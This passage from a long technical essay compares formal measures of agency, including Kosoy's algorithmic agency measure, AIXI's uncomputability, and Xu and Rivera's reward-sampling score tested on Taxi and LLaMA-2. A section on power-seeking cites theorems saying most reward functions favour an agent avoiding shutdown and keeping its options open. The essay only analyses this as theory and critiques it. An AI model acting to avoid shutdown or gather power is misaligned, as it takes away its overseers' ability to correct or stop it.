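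The definition assigns little goal-directedness to the troublesome cases. "A point for every press of A" explains the jammed button, but the shortest policy that does as well is about as short as the goal, so the difference is about zero. A utility function that gives all histories the same score fits the coin-tossed table, but "always A" does as well as the table under it. Shah's utility function also fits the table, but it is at least as long as the behaviour it explains. A commenter objected to Kosoy that a simple wrapper converts any policy into a utility function of nearly the same length, so the policy could never be much more complex than its goal. Kosoy agreed that this is true of the wrapped goal, but replied that g is therefore determined by other goals, for which the difference can be large.

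### A cheap way to hide a policy in the prior

Kosoy argues that writing the policy into the prior cannot inflate a score, because the difference in complexity would then disappear. The original formula does not guarantee this. The divergence is large when ζ gives very little weight to environments that have substantial weight in ζ₀, but adding a new environment to ζ increases the divergence only slightly, however complex that environment is.

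The coin-tossed table for ten presses has 349,525 entries, but a player who follows it can reach only 1,023 of them, because the others concern histories in which the player has already departed from it. Suppose a trap environment gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability for each press while the player follows the table, and gives no reward from the first departure onwards. The prior ζ gives this trap almost all the probability and leaves 1/32,768 for ζ₀. Each of ζ₀'s environments keeps at least 1/32,768 of its former probability, so replacing ζ₀ with ζ adds at most log₂ 32,768 = 15 bits to its code length.

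Under this prior, any departure from the table loses at least about 1/1,024 in expected payments. The loss is smallest when the player departs only at the tenth press after one particular run of payments. A player could gain at most 10/32,768 in all the other environments together, which is less. Any policy that does as well as the table must therefore reproduce all 1,023 coin tosses, and its shortest program almost certainly has about 1,000 bits or more. The goal, "add up the first ten payments", is short. The original formula therefore gives the random table a score of about 1,000 bits, minus the few needed to state the goal and the prior.

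Kosoy's 2023 version closes this gap, although Kosoy does not present it as a repair. It is called the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure and appears as one direction in a long research agenda for a mathematical theory of agents:

$$g(\pi):=\sup_{U,M}\Big(\min_{\pi'\,:\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]}K(\pi')\;-\;K(U,M)\Big)$$

In the 2023 version, the observer chooses a universal machine M, with Solomonoff prior ζ_M, instead of any prior close enough to ζ₀. The explanation's complexity is K(U, M), the length of the shortest program that specifies the goal and the machine together, so information they share counts only once. A machine that gives the trap most of the probability has to contain the 1,023 coin tosses, so its description is about as long as the behaviour and the advantage disappears. The 2023 version also requires the utility function to be computable,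 with values between 0 and 1, and defines g as the largest difference any explanation can achieve (formally a "sup", or least upper bound). Below, g refers to this version unless the original is mentioned.

### Computable policies have finite scores

Any policy does as well as itself, so if π is computable, the shortest policy that does as well as π has at most K(π) bits. Subtracting the length of the explanation can only lower this number, so g(π) is at most K(π), up to a small constant. Kosoy interprets g as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. The jammed button can have only a few such bits. A policy run by a machine with n internal states has a complexity of at most about n log n bits, and Kosoy leaves open whether, for every n, some such policy has a g close to that bound.

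A policy's score can therefore be infinite only if no computable policy does as well under the chosen goal and prior. Such a policy must also be optimal for that goal and prior. If it fell short of the highest expected utility, a long enough finite table of an optimal policy's actions, as in Leike and Hutter's construction, would beat it. A finite table is computable, so the score for that goal would be finite.

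Computable policies can nevertheless have arbitrarily high scores. Fix a goal U and a machine M for which no computable policy is optimal. Only finitely many policies have programs of at most n bits, and all of them fall short of the maximum. Lookup tables come arbitrarily close to the maximum, so some longer computable policy beats them all. Let π be the shortest policy that does. Any policy that does as well as π also beats them all, so it can't be shorter than π. Hence g(π) is at least K(π) − K(U, M), which is within a constant of the limit for a computable policy.

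This proves that such policies exist, but not that anyone could find them. A short program that found π would be a short description of π. The familiar approximations of AIXI come from short programs, so they cannot score high in this way.

### Why no computable policy does as well as AIXI

Kosoy lists AIXI's infinite score, without proof, among several properties that are easy to check. Xu and Rivera (2024) repeat the claim in one sentence of an appendix to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also without proof.

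The natural explanation of AIXI takes U to be the discounted sum of rewards and M to be the reference machine behind AIXI's prior. Both have finite descriptions, so the score is infinite if no computable policy has an expected reward as high as AIXI's. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove the closely related result that AIXI is not computable on any universal machine. But they call a policy optimal only if it makes a best choice after every possible history, whereas g compares expected utility at the start. A computable policy might make mistakes only after histories that have no chance of occurring, in which case it could match AIXI's expected reward at the start without being optimal in their sense.

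Their proof can be extended to exclude this. Suppose a computable policy π has the same expected reward as AIXI. Consider an environment μ, which Leike and Hutter call adversarial, that gives a reward of 0 as long as the player does what π would do, and 1 at every step after the first departure. Since π is computable, μ is too, so the prior gives μ some positive weight w, perhaps one in a billion.

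If π plays in μ, it receives 0 forever. A Bayesian mixture learns to predict the rewards of the policy the player is following, so after enough zeros the expected future reward from continuing falls below a fraction w of the maximum. Because μ assigns probability 1 to every zero, its weight relative to the environments that remain has not fallen below w. Departing would bring full reward in μ, so under the mixture it is worth at least a fraction w of the maximum, which is more than continuing with π.

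A player who follows π sees this run of zeros with prior probability at least w, because μ produces it with certainty. A policy that copies π up to that point and then departs therefore has a strictly higher expected reward at the start than π. This contradicts the assumption that π did as well as AIXI, which has the highest possible expected reward. Because π reaches this history with positive probability, AIXI's infinite score does not depend on what it would do in situations it could never meet.

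The argument excludes every computable policy, so it does not matter how AIXI chooses between equally good actions. The Solomonoff prior also gives some probability to programs that stop producing observations, but Kosoy defines utility only on endless histories. Leike and Hutter consider two ways of counting the rewards in histories that stop, and AIXI is uncomputable under both.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

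Being uncomputable comes in degrees. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that answers at once whether any given program halts. What a program can compute with this device is exactly what an ordinary program can compute in the limit, by revising a guess that eventually settles. A stronger oracle answers the same question about programs that use the weaker one, and so on up. Leike and Hutter prove upper limits on how many levels of oracle an AIXI with an infinite horizon needs:

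| What the policy has to choose | Levels if only rewards in endless histories count | Levels if every reward received counts |
|---|---|---|
| A best action | 3 | 2 |
| An action whose value is within a fixed margin of the best | 2 | 1 |

Hutter had described AIXI as computable in the limit, but Leike and Hutter show that by default it is not, for two reasons. The first is that actions can tie. A program that computes the values of two actions ever more precisely can discover that they differ, but may never confirm that they are equal. Accepting any action whose value is within a fixed margin of the best avoids this problem. The second reason is that the original definition of expected reward for an infinite horizon counts only rewards in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and the environment then stops, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues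 with no further reward. Under this definition, AIXI chooses the second action. Counting every reward received leads it to the more sensible choice and lowers its level of incomputability by one.

Even when one action is better by a fixed margin, identifying it can be impossible for an ordinary program. In one construction for agents with a finite lifetime, the environment behaves like the usual mixture until the observations encode a number n. One action then gives a reward of 1/2 at every later step. The other gives a reward of 1 if the nth program halts, and otherwise the environment stops. Leike and Hutter give this environment enough weight that the better action's value is always at least 1/8 higher. A policy that stays within 1/9 of the best value after every history, for whatever lifetime it is given, therefore has to solve the halting problem.

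None of these distinctions affects g, which is infinite whether an optimal policy needs one level of oracle or three. AIXI's score would be finite, however, if g counted every policy whose expected utility at the start was within one part in a billion of AIXI's, because a stored table of AIXI's early actions would then qualify. The halting example does not prevent this, because histories that spell out large numbers are too improbable, or come too late, to affect the starting value much. AIXI's infinite score therefore depends on excluding every policy that falls short of AIXI's expected reward by even the smallest amount.

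The result also depends on what counts as a description. M is a short program that takes infinitely long to give exact probabilities, and K(U, M) counts only the program's length. The policies π′, however, have to produce each action in finite time. If the same standard applied to both, the one-line equation would either count as a short description of AIXI's behaviour or fail to count as a short description of its prior. Kosoy regards the unbounded version as only a toy model, partly because it ignores computing time.

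### Finite lifetimes and bad priors

AIXI's score is finite if it has a fixed last step, because only finitely many histories then matter and a table can store the best action for each. For ten presses of the box, the table has 349,525 entries of one bit each, so g is at most about 350,000 if the player does something simple after the tenth press. This limit is higher for a longer lifetime but still finite. Hutter's one-line equation has a last step m, so it describes a different policy for each m, and that policy can always be chosen to have a finite score. When Leike and Hutter call the finite-lifetime AIXI uncomputable, they mean that no single program can output the right table for every m.

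A bad prior can make such an agent's score tiny. On the machine that randomly swaps the agent's actions, all policies tie throughout a finite lifetime, so "always A" is a legitimate version of AIXI. This policy is computable and only a few bits long, so its g is at most a few bits.

Kosoy writes that AIXI becomes computable on some machines, and gives the example of an agent that repeats one action forever because it fears that any other action would lead to an inescapable hell. With an infinite horizon, this claim, taken literally, conflicts with the theorem that AIXI is uncomputable on every universal machine. The dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow a chosen policy only while that policy's expected reward stays above a threshold.

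In the earlier example with the trap, AIXI might try B if A stopped giving any reward. It has to abandon A in some such environment, because otherwise "always A" would be an optimal computable policy, which the theorem excludes. No program can compute all of AIXI's actions on these unrewarding histories, so its g is infinite.

AIXI with a dogmatic prior is therefore perfectly goal-directed, yet in a box where A keeps giving a reward of 0.3, it chooses A forever, like a jammed button. One can defend this result on the grounds that a policy includes what the agent would do in other circumstances, and that a person who keeps going back to a mediocre restaurant for fear of worse ones is still an agent. But an observer of the box would see nothing to suggest an infinite score, and nobody could tell from the score that the agent was missing most of the available reward.

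AIXI's method can yield a computable policy over an infinite horizon only if the prior leaves out some computable environments. For example, a player might consider only the two environments of the box. The player's best policy is then to try A and stay with whichever button gives reward, and the policy's g is at most the few bits needed to write it down. But this prior is not Solomonoff's, so the player is not strictly AIXI.

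### Many policies share the maximum

The proof does not require the utility function to be a sum of rewards. Suppose the box has a light, and an agent wants the light to be on for as much time as possible, with later steps counting for less. The adversarial environment now keeps the light off while the player follows π, instead of giving a reward of 0, and turns it on after the first departure, instead of giving a reward of 1. The rest of the proof is the same, provided that a history that stops counts as having no more light. The optimal policy for this goal therefore also has infinite g.

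The same substitution works for any simple, discounted goal that depends on an observation the environment can give or withhold. For example, it works for the agent that tries to *minimise* its reward, if a low reward counts as success and a history that stops counts as failure. Υ puts that agent at the bottom of its scale, whereas g gives it the same score as AIXI, which improves on Υ as a measure of agency.

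The condition on the goal excludes some cases, such as "a point for every press of A". These points depend only on the player's own actions, so a player who presses A gets them in any environment. The best policy is therefore "always A", which is computable.

Each universal machine has its own AIXI, so changing the machine gives further maximal policies. Kosoy accordingly speaks of the AIXI *associated* with a utility function. The unbounded g does not rank these policies against each other. It cannot place an AIXI that explores sensibly above one that expects a trap, or distinguish an agent whose goal is reward from one whose goal is to have a light on. AIXI is therefore one of several maxima of g, whereas under Υ it alone ranks first for given weights, apart from ties.

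### Does the reference machine matter?

Kosoy claims that changing the reference machine changes g by at most a constant. This is easy to prove in the 2023 version. The machine M that supplies the prior is part of the explanation, and the observer searches over all such machines, so the reference machine is used only to measure K(π′) and K(U, M). If switching reference machines changes every complexity by at most c bits, the difference between two complexities changes by at most 2c bits. A policy with infinite g on one reference machine therefore has infinite g on all of them.

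The original formula needs a further argument because there the reference machine also determines ζ₀. Suppose an explanation gives environment 2 of the box a tiny probability η. If ζ₀ gives the two environments weights 2/3 and 1/3, the penalty for this prior is roughly (1/3) log₂(1/η) bits. On a machine that swaps the two weights, the penalty roughly doubles, and the increase grows without bound as η approaches 0. The usual constant for K is therefore not enough to prove Kosoy's claim about g. This doesn't refute the claim, because another explanation might do better on the new machine. A finite penalty stays finite when the machine changes, so here too the set of policies with infinite g is the same on every machine.

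Invariance up to a constant is an advantage over Υ, but it does not make every comparison meaningful. If g can differ by up to 1,000 bits between two machines, a policy with g of 600 on one might have g near zero on the other. Without an agreed machine, only scores that are infinite or well above the constant are very informative.

### Is a high score rare?

A useful measure of agency should not give high scores to policies produced by chance. If a short program writes out a policy in full, K(π) is small, so g must be small too, because g ≤ K(π). But a short program that can toss coins can easily produce policies of very high complexity, and for these the bound allows a high g. Kosoy expects most of these policies to have low g, but has not proved it.

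When proposing the original definition, Kosoy suggested that for any computable method of choosing policies at random, the probability of a score of at least G should approach zero as G grows. The trap built around the coin-tossed table shows that the formula as written lacks this property. For a game of m presses, the table contributes 2^m − 1 coin tosses that any equally good policy must reproduce, while the penalty for the prior grows only slightly faster than m. The observer can choose m as large as needed, so a player who tosses a coin before every press of an endless game almost certainly has a policy whose score exceeds any given G.

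Kosoy conjectures that, in the 2023 version, if a program turns coin tosses into a policy, the policy's average g is at most about the length of the program. Xu and Rivera likewise say that random policies receive a g near zero. The corrected penalty on the prior makes this plausible, since an explanation that contains the coin tosses is now penalized for them. But g depends on the best of all possible explanations, and ruling out one contrived explanation does not rule out the others.

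Kosoy has also proposed a variant that measures rarity more directly. It uses the probability that a randomly generated program does as well, converted into bits, instead of the length of the shortest policy that does as well. If the shortest such program has n bits, the probability of generating it is at least about 2^(−n), so the variant never exceeds g by more than a constant. Whether it can be much lower than g is an open problem. Kosoy slightly prefers g, because there is no known proof for the variant that computable policies can come close to the upper limit set by their own complexity.

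## The view that an agent is a policy suited to many goals

Nobody can compute g, because it depends on shortest programs and on the best of infinitely many explanations. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (Xu, Ngo and Soto, 2024) proposed a definition that researchers can estimate from samples. In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and no built-in reward function, a policy counts as goal-directed if it is more likely to have come from drawing a goal at random and pursuing it than from drawing actions at random. Xu and Rivera extended the method to larger systems later that year.

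### Three ways to draw a policy

The definition uses three random procedures:

- Uniform policy sampling picks an action at random in every state, so all policies are equally likely.
- Uniform reward sampling draws a reward between −1 and 1 for every state or transition, and then takes a policy that is optimal for those rewards.
- Uniform sparsity sampling gives random rewards to only some of the states or transitions, leaves the rest at or near zero, and again takes an optimal policy.

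A policy's score is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these procedures. The basic version is

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{reward sampling})}{P(\pi\mid\text{policy sampling})}$$

If there are N policies, policy sampling gives each a probability of 1/N, so G(π) is N times the probability that reward sampling produces π. A high score therefore means π is optimal for an unusually large share of reward functions. The scores average 1 across all policies, and none can exceed N. The score is therefore bounded in a finite decision problem, although Xu and Rivera describe its range as extending to infinity.

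The definition answers Shah's objection, that every policy is optimal for some reward function, by counting the reward functions a policy suits instead of looking for a single one. A reward function tailored to a policy set by coin tosses may well exist, but it is one of very many, and a random draw is unlikely to pick it or an equivalent one. Xu and Rivera add that a goal-directed policy should do well on many reward functions because this indicates that it can generalise across states and tasks. They also want a definition that requires no knowledge of a system's internal structure.

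### An example with two states

Suppose there are two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". A policy assigns one action to each state, so there are four policies, and policy sampling gives each a probability of 1/4.

If the rewards are on states, one state almost certainly has a higher reward than the other, and the best policy is to go to that state and remain there. Each state is the better one half the time, so "go to state 1 and remain" and "go to state 2 and remain" each have probability 1/2 under reward sampling and score (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. "Always stay" and "always switch" both score 0 because neither is ever the best policy. "Always stay" leaves an agent that starts in the worse state stuck there, and "always switch" keeps leaving the better state.

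The scores change if the rewards are on transitions. There are then four independent rewards, one for each action in each state. An agent that gives no weight to the future compares only the two rewards available in its present state. In each state, each action has the higher reward half the time, so all four policies have probability 1/4 and score 1.

A very patient agent instead compares the average rewards of three loops: staying in state 1, staying in state 2, and alternating between them. Alternating earns the average of two random rewards, which is higher than both of the others with probability 7/24. Each of the other two loops is best with probability 17/48.

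| Policy | Rewards on states | Rewards on transitions, no weight on the future | Rewards on transitions, very patient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to state 1 and remain | 2 | 1 | 1.42 |
| Go to state 2 and remain | 2 | 1 | 1.42 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 1.17 |
| Always stay | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The same four policies thus get three different sets of scores, depending on where the rewards are and how much the future counts.

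A comment on Xu, Ngo and Soto's proposal gives another reason to be suspicious of "always switch". An agent that leaves state 1 for state 2 to pursue a distant goal must consider state 2 a better place from which to reach it. If it then returns to state 1, it must also consider state 1 better, which is a contradiction. The contradiction disappears if every step can bring its own payoff, because the agent might get utility from switching itself. John Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) makes the general point that short-term utility can rationalise any assignment of values to states, while long-term utility alone can rationalise only some of them.

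### Estimating the score with a classifier

The two-state problem is small enough to count by hand. With ten states and four actions there are 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million, and a sample of random reward functions will hardly ever produce the policy of interest. Tiny changes in the rewards can also change which policy is best. In Xu and Rivera's example, an agent can reach a valuable state by two equally good paths. The slightest extra reward on one path makes every policy that uses the other suboptimal.

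Their solution is to reverse the question and estimate how likely it is that a given policy came from reward sampling. Imagine tossing a fair coin and drawing a policy by reward sampling if it lands heads, and by policy sampling if it lands tails. Let u and v be the probabilities of drawing π by the two methods, and let P be the probability that the coin landed heads, given that π came out. By Bayes' rule,

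$$P=\frac{\tfrac12u}{\tfrac12u+\tfrac12v}=\frac{u}{u+v},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{u/(u+v)}{v/(u+v)}=\frac{u}{v}=G(\pi)$$

For "go to state 1 and remain", u is 1/2 and v is 1/4, so P is 2/3 and the score is again 2.

To estimate P, the researcher generates many policies by both methods, labels them, and trains a classifier to predict the label. The formula is exact only if the classifier's probabilities are exact. A real classifier uses whatever differences it can find between the two sets of policies, including accidental ones. Small errors in P also have a large effect on the score near the ends of the scale. For example, raising P from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the score from 99 to 999. Xu and Rivera suggest reducing this problem by comparing sparse with ordinary rewards, comparing ordinary rewards with random policies, and multiplying the two ratios.

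### Sparse rewards and near-optimal policies

Real systems are almost never exactly optimal for anything interesting, so Xu and Rivera let the procedure first draw a tolerance and then take any policy whose expected reward is within that tolerance of the best, for example by stopping training early.

They prefer sparse reward functions because these seem simpler, since rewarding a few transitions takes less information to specify than giving every transition its own number. Sparsity plays the role that program length plays in Kosoy's measure, but the two can rank reward functions differently. "One point for entering any even-numbered state" is short to state but rewards entry to half the states. Ten rewards scattered at random over a million transitions are very sparse, yet listing their locations takes nearly 200 bits.

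Sparse rewards also produce ties between policies. Suppose there are three states, each reachable from the others, and the only reward is a penalty in state 3. Staying in state 1 forever is optimal, but so is alternating aimlessly between states 1 and 2. Sparsity sampling will sometimes draw the aimless policy, whereas ordinary reward sampling on states never does, because one of the two states is always better. The ratio of sparse to ordinary probability is therefore infinite for a policy with no apparent goal. Xu and Rivera prevent this in their larger experiments by giving the remaining states tiny random rewards instead of exact zeros.

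### Tests on 10,000 small decision problems

The researchers first tested the method on 10,000 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every action had a deterministic outcome, and in every state at least one action left the state unchanged. For half of the problems, they sampled rewards and solved for an optimal policy. For the other half, they chose an action for each state at random. They then trained two kinds of classifier, a logistic regression and a small neural network, to distinguish the optimal policies from the random ones without seeing the rewards.

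The most predictive feature was the number of states in which the policy stays put. The second was the number of "out-arrows", meaning the states directly reachable from those the policy visits, and the third was the number of steps before the policy enters a loop. Optimal policies tended to stay put less often and to pass through states with more out-arrows. Combining features added only 0.01 to 0.04 to the accuracy, and the neural network did no better than the logistic regression.

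The result about staying put makes sense because a random policy with four actions stays put in roughly a quarter of the states, regardless of their value, while an optimal policy leaves mediocre states and stops only in good ones. The classifier therefore found a real sign of goal pursuit, but that sign depends on a feature built into every problem.

The pattern was weaker in less regular problems. Xu, Ngo and Soto drew 10,000 reward functions for a problem with random transitions and found that the optimal policies were spread almost evenly. The most common one appeared between one and three times, and making the rewards sparser did not change this. But the test was not very sensitive. If the problem had about a million policies, 10,000 draws would contain few repeats even if some policies were several times more likely than others.

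The classifiers also could not tell policies optimal for sparse rewards from policies optimal for ordinary rewards, though they could tell either kind from a random policy. This is less surprising given that the sparsity was mild, since the number of rewarded transitions was equally likely to be anything from 1 to the total, and so on average about half of the transitions still had rewards. In the two-state example with rewards on states, sparsity makes no difference. If only one state has a reward, the agent goes there when the reward is positive and to the other state when it is negative, so the probabilities remain 1/2 and 1/2. The preference for sparse rewards, which was supposed to bring in simplicity, therefore had no demonstrated effect in the setting where the definition is exact.

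### Power-seeking and retargetability

The researchers took the idea of counting exits from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). That paper defines a state's power as, roughly, the average reward an agent could get from there on if its reward function were drawn at random. For rewards between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can remain, or move to one other state and remain there, has a power of 2/3, because the agent can pick the better of two random rewards. Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to keep such options open. If a reward function favours the choice with fewer options, swapping some of its rewards between states produces one that favours the choice with more. Since being shut down usually leaves an agent no options, most reward functions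 also favour avoiding it. The classifiers' reliance on exits and on staying put thus agrees with this theorem, but it is not independent evidence that the score measures agency.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result from optimal policies to any retargetable procedure, meaning one whose choices can be redirected to other outcomes by changing an input such as the reward function. This matters because, as the paper points out, trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. Xu and Rivera suggest that their score measures retargetability too, since a policy that is optimal for many reward functions tends to be retargetable. But retargetability is a property of the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The policy "go to state 1 and remain" is optimal for half of all reward functions only because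 they happen to call for the same behaviour, and it still goes to state 1 when the reward moves to state 2.

The score can also be low for an agent that pursues an unusual goal perfectly. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar objection to Turner and colleagues. An agent that values being shut down will shut itself down, and we learn little about what it will do from the fact that most rearrangements of its values would favour staying on. Thorstad objects to using such theorems to predict that AI systems will disempower people, but the point also applies to the score. Reward sampling will rarely produce a policy that goes straight to shutdown, so the score rates such a policy as less goal-directed than one that keeps its options open.

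### Do short-sighted policies score low?

A policy that pursues only immediate rewards might do little harm, so a measure intended to identify dangerous systems should not score it highly. Xu and Rivera offer what they call a loose argument that the measure does not. If an optimal policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward in some state, they reason, that reward must be very large. Many other policies that take the same action there would then also be optimal, so reward sampling would rarely pick this particular policy.

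The last step is mistaken. When rewards vary continuously, exact ties have probability zero, so each reward function has only one optimal policy, apart from actions with identical effects. Other policies may match it in one state, but they aren't optimal because they choose worse actions in other states. The mistaken reasoning would also apply to far-sighted policies, since each of them shares its action in any given state with many other policies.

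The two-state example also contradicts the conclusion. With rewards on states, an agent that looks only one step ahead moves to the better state and stays there. Its policy scores 2, the highest possible. With rewards on transitions and no weight on the future, every policy is optimal only in a short-sighted sense, and all of them get the average score of 1.

The claim has some merit when the procedure draws rewards for a patient agent. A short-sighted agent would always stay if staying gave slightly more reward than switching in both states, and "always stay" scores 0 in the last column of the table. But the low score comes from the discount factor chosen for the sampling. Xu and Rivera also report that high-scoring policies tended to pursue long-term reward in their experiments, which used a discount factor of 0.9. The policies they drew by reward sampling were far-sighted because the researchers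 had optimised them for long-term reward.

### The Taxi tests

Xu and Rivera next applied the method to Taxi, a standard test problem with 500 states and 6 actions, in which a program drives a taxi around a small grid to pick up a passenger and drop them off at the right place. They trained 50 policies on ordinary random rewards and 50 on sparse ones, with substantial rewards in only 1% of states. Each policy trained for 10,000 episodes, or runs of the game. Because training does not draw evenly from all the good policies, the ratio of probabilities is only approximate here.

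A neural network operating on the graph of states learned to tell the two sets apart well. Xu and Rivera then used an ensemble of 40 such classifiers to rate policies from outside the training sets, to see whether the ratings matched intuitions about goal-directedness.

The researchers expected policies trained on Taxi's real reward function to look fairly sparse, since most of the reward comes from a successful delivery, but the classifiers placed them firmly with the ordinary rewards. Policies that planned ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates many possible sequences of moves, were not rated as clearly more goal-directed than the policies they were built on. The researchers were also surprised that changing policies to stay put less often moved the ratings further towards ordinary reward sampling.

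The most damaging result came from policies that Xu and Rivera spoiled by changing 70 to 80 actions in each so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This makes a policy incoherent by Wentworth's standard, but the ratings hardly changed. They also hardly changed when the researchers then swapped every action in these policies with its neighbour in the game's numbering, which turns north into south, east into west, and picking up into dropping off. The swap doesn't change how often a policy stays put, and Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers were probably measuring something like that.

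An earlier round of the Taxi tests, in April 2024, had looked more encouraging. Its training sets also had 50 policies of each kind, but those policies had only 1,000 episodes of training, and the sparse rewards were on terminal states. The classifiers rated policies trained on the real Taxi reward as sparse, as expected. But the rating began to fall once those policies had trained for more than about 10,000 episodes, although by then they were, if anything, better at the task. In the later round, the rating no longer depended on the length of training, but the classifiers placed the same kind of policy at the opposite end of the scale from sparse.

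Xu and Rivera attribute the later ratings to the fact that a taxi can earn the large delivery reward only once per episode, whereas a policy trained on random sparse rewards can return to a good state and collect its reward repeatedly. This is plausible, but it means that the classifier had learned to recognize policies trained on repeatable sparse rewards, which is narrower than recognizing goal-directedness.

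They call the tests inconclusive, partly because there is no agreed list of goal-directed policies to check against. If a rating clashes with intuition, either the classifier or the intuition may be wrong. They investigated the second possibility for Wentworth's standard by tracking how far a taxi program's estimated values departed from it during training. The gap should have shrunk as the program improved, but it grew. Success at the task can't settle the matter either, because they were also trying to find out whether training for success makes a policy goal-directed.

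### The test on a language model

The last experiment, from 2024, used LLaMA-2-7B, a small open language model that Meta released in 2023. A language model has too many possible inputs to list its states, so Xu and Rivera used an analogue of sparse and ordinary rewards. They fine-tuned copies of the model on school mathematics problems. The training signal came from every token, or word fragment, in the text for the "dense" copies, and from only one or ten random tokens per text for the "sparse" copies.

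They trained a classifier on the models' internal activations and tested it on copies fine-tuned with a different set of mathematics problems. It ranked the one-token copies as most sparse, then the ten-token copies, then the dense copies, and it recognised the dense copies with more than 70% accuracy. It also labelled a model trained by direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, as sparse about 66% of the time.

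The ranking shows that the classifier picked up a trace of training that carried over to new data, but it is doubtful that this trace has anything to do with goals. One token chosen at random gives, on average, the same training signal as all the tokens, but with more noise, so the sparse and dense copies were learning the same objective, to predict the text, from different amounts of feedback. In a decision problem, by contrast, removing most of the rewards changes what the agent is trying to achieve. Xu and Rivera warn that the classifier may have learned quirks of their fine-tuning process, and they did not try it on other models. No follow-up with newer models seems to have appeared.

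### How the world is divided into states

Even with a perfect classifier, the score would depend on how someone divides the world into states. If there are n states, each reachable from all the others in one step, and rewards are assigned to states at random, there are nⁿ policies. The best policy is always to go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. There are n policies of this kind, one for each state, and each scores nⁿ/n, which is 2 with two states, 9 with three and a billion with ten. The behaviour is the same in each case, but the score grows because there are more alternative ways to behave.

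Redrawing the boundaries between states can also change which behaviour most reward functions favour. In the two-state example, splitting state 2 into ten linked copies with independent rewards reduces the probability that state 1 is best from 1/2 to 1/11. Thorstad imagines replacing an agent's shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of linked states that the agent can never leave, where it harmlessly counts sheep. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. One could object that a sensible agent would value all these states about equally, since counting one sheep is hardly different from counting another. But anyone who accepts that objection can no longer infer much from shutdown being a single state.

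A defender can reply that the states and rewards should reflect the goals that systems are likely to have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others, since designers try to specify good ones. Choosing a realistic distribution would make the score more meaningful, but the score would then depend heavily on that choice, as Υ depends on the choice of reference machine.

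The dependence is most severe for policies that act on whole histories, as AIXI does. A history never repeats, so if each history is a separate state, the agent can never return to one. Suppose each sequence of presses on the box is a state with its own independent random reward, and ignore the payments. Swapping everything that follows A with everything that follows B leaves the distribution of rewards unchanged, and the same is true at every later press. Every policy, including "always A" and the table filled in by coin tosses, is therefore optimal equally often and scores exactly 1. Uniform reward sampling can distinguish policies only if the same state can come up more than once, or if the distribution gives related histories related rewards. A preference for reward functions with short programs, which Xu and Rivera mention as an alternative to sparsity, would do the latter.

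## Whether a simple policy can be highly agentic

A program that finds its way out of mazes can be very short. Whether such a program can also be highly agentic depends on how a definition treats the many goals it might consider. Legg–Hutter intelligence averages a policy's results over all of them. Kosoy's g uses only the goal that explains the policy best, and the score that Xu and Rivera define counts the goals for which the policy is optimal. All three give low marks to a table filled in by coin tosses, but they disagree about other policies:

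| Policy | Legg–Hutter intelligence (average) | g (single best goal) | Uniform reward sampling (count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take action A | Low, because A pays in only some environments | A few bits at most | Anything from zero to the maximum, depending on the decision problem |
| Random lookup table | Low, about the same as acting at random | Probably near zero, though there is no proof | Usually zero |
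| Short maze-solving program | Low, because it does well only in mazes | No more than the program's length | The maximum, in a maze without loops |
| AIXI | The maximum | Infinite | 1, the average score, if each history is a separate state |

A program's length does not directly affect its Legg–Hutter intelligence. According to *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, the score rises with an agent's flexibility and power. However, g cannot exceed the length of the shortest program for the policy.

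### A constant action that suits many goals

The count and g differ most on constant actions. In a corridor of ten squares, an agent can stay where it is or move one square left or right. The end squares allow two choices each and the other eight allow three, so there are 2² × 3⁸ = 26,244 policies. If each square has a random reward and the agent is very patient, the best policy is to walk to the square with the highest reward and stay there. Only ten policies do this, one for each square. Each is optimal for a tenth of all reward functions and scores 26,244/10, or about 2,624. The other policies score zero.

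One of the ten is "always move right", which takes the agent to the right-hand end, where the wall stops it. A clockwork toy that rolls forward until it hits something follows the same policy, so it gets the highest possible score. In a corridor of 100 squares, that score is more than 10⁴⁵.

The toy's g is a few bits in either corridor, because a program of a few bits produces its behaviour. A high count means that many goals require the same behaviour, which may be trivial to produce, whereas g is high only if the behaviour is hard to produce.

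One can defend the count because a person who wanted to be at the right-hand end would walk there in exactly the same way, so no measure of behaviour could distinguish the person from the toy in this corridor. They would behave differently only if the corridor changed, for example if someone put a closed door in it.

### The case for simplicity

In *Goals and short descriptions*, Michele Campolo (2020) argues that simplicity is a sign of agency by comparing behaviour across environments of different sizes. Suppose a policy for a maze lists one of four directions for each square. A list chosen at random takes 200 bits for a maze of 100 squares and 20,000 bits for a maze of 10,000. A maze-solving program can instead combine a general learning procedure with a reward function that gives 1 for the exit and the same small penalty everywhere else. A program that computes this reward from a map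 only has to recognise the exit, so it can be equally short for both mazes.

Campolo writes such a policy as π = RL(p(D)). Here D is the map, p is the procedure that turns the map into a reward function, and RL is an ideal learning procedure that turns the reward function into a policy. It follows that

$$K(\pi\mid D)\le K(p)+c$$

where K(π | D) is the length of the shortest program that outputs π when given D, and c is the length of the learning procedure. The right-hand side does not depend on the size of the maze. If the reward function instead gives every square its own value without any pattern, p has to list those values and the description is as long as the random table. "It is trying to get out" is therefore a compressed description of what the program does in every maze.

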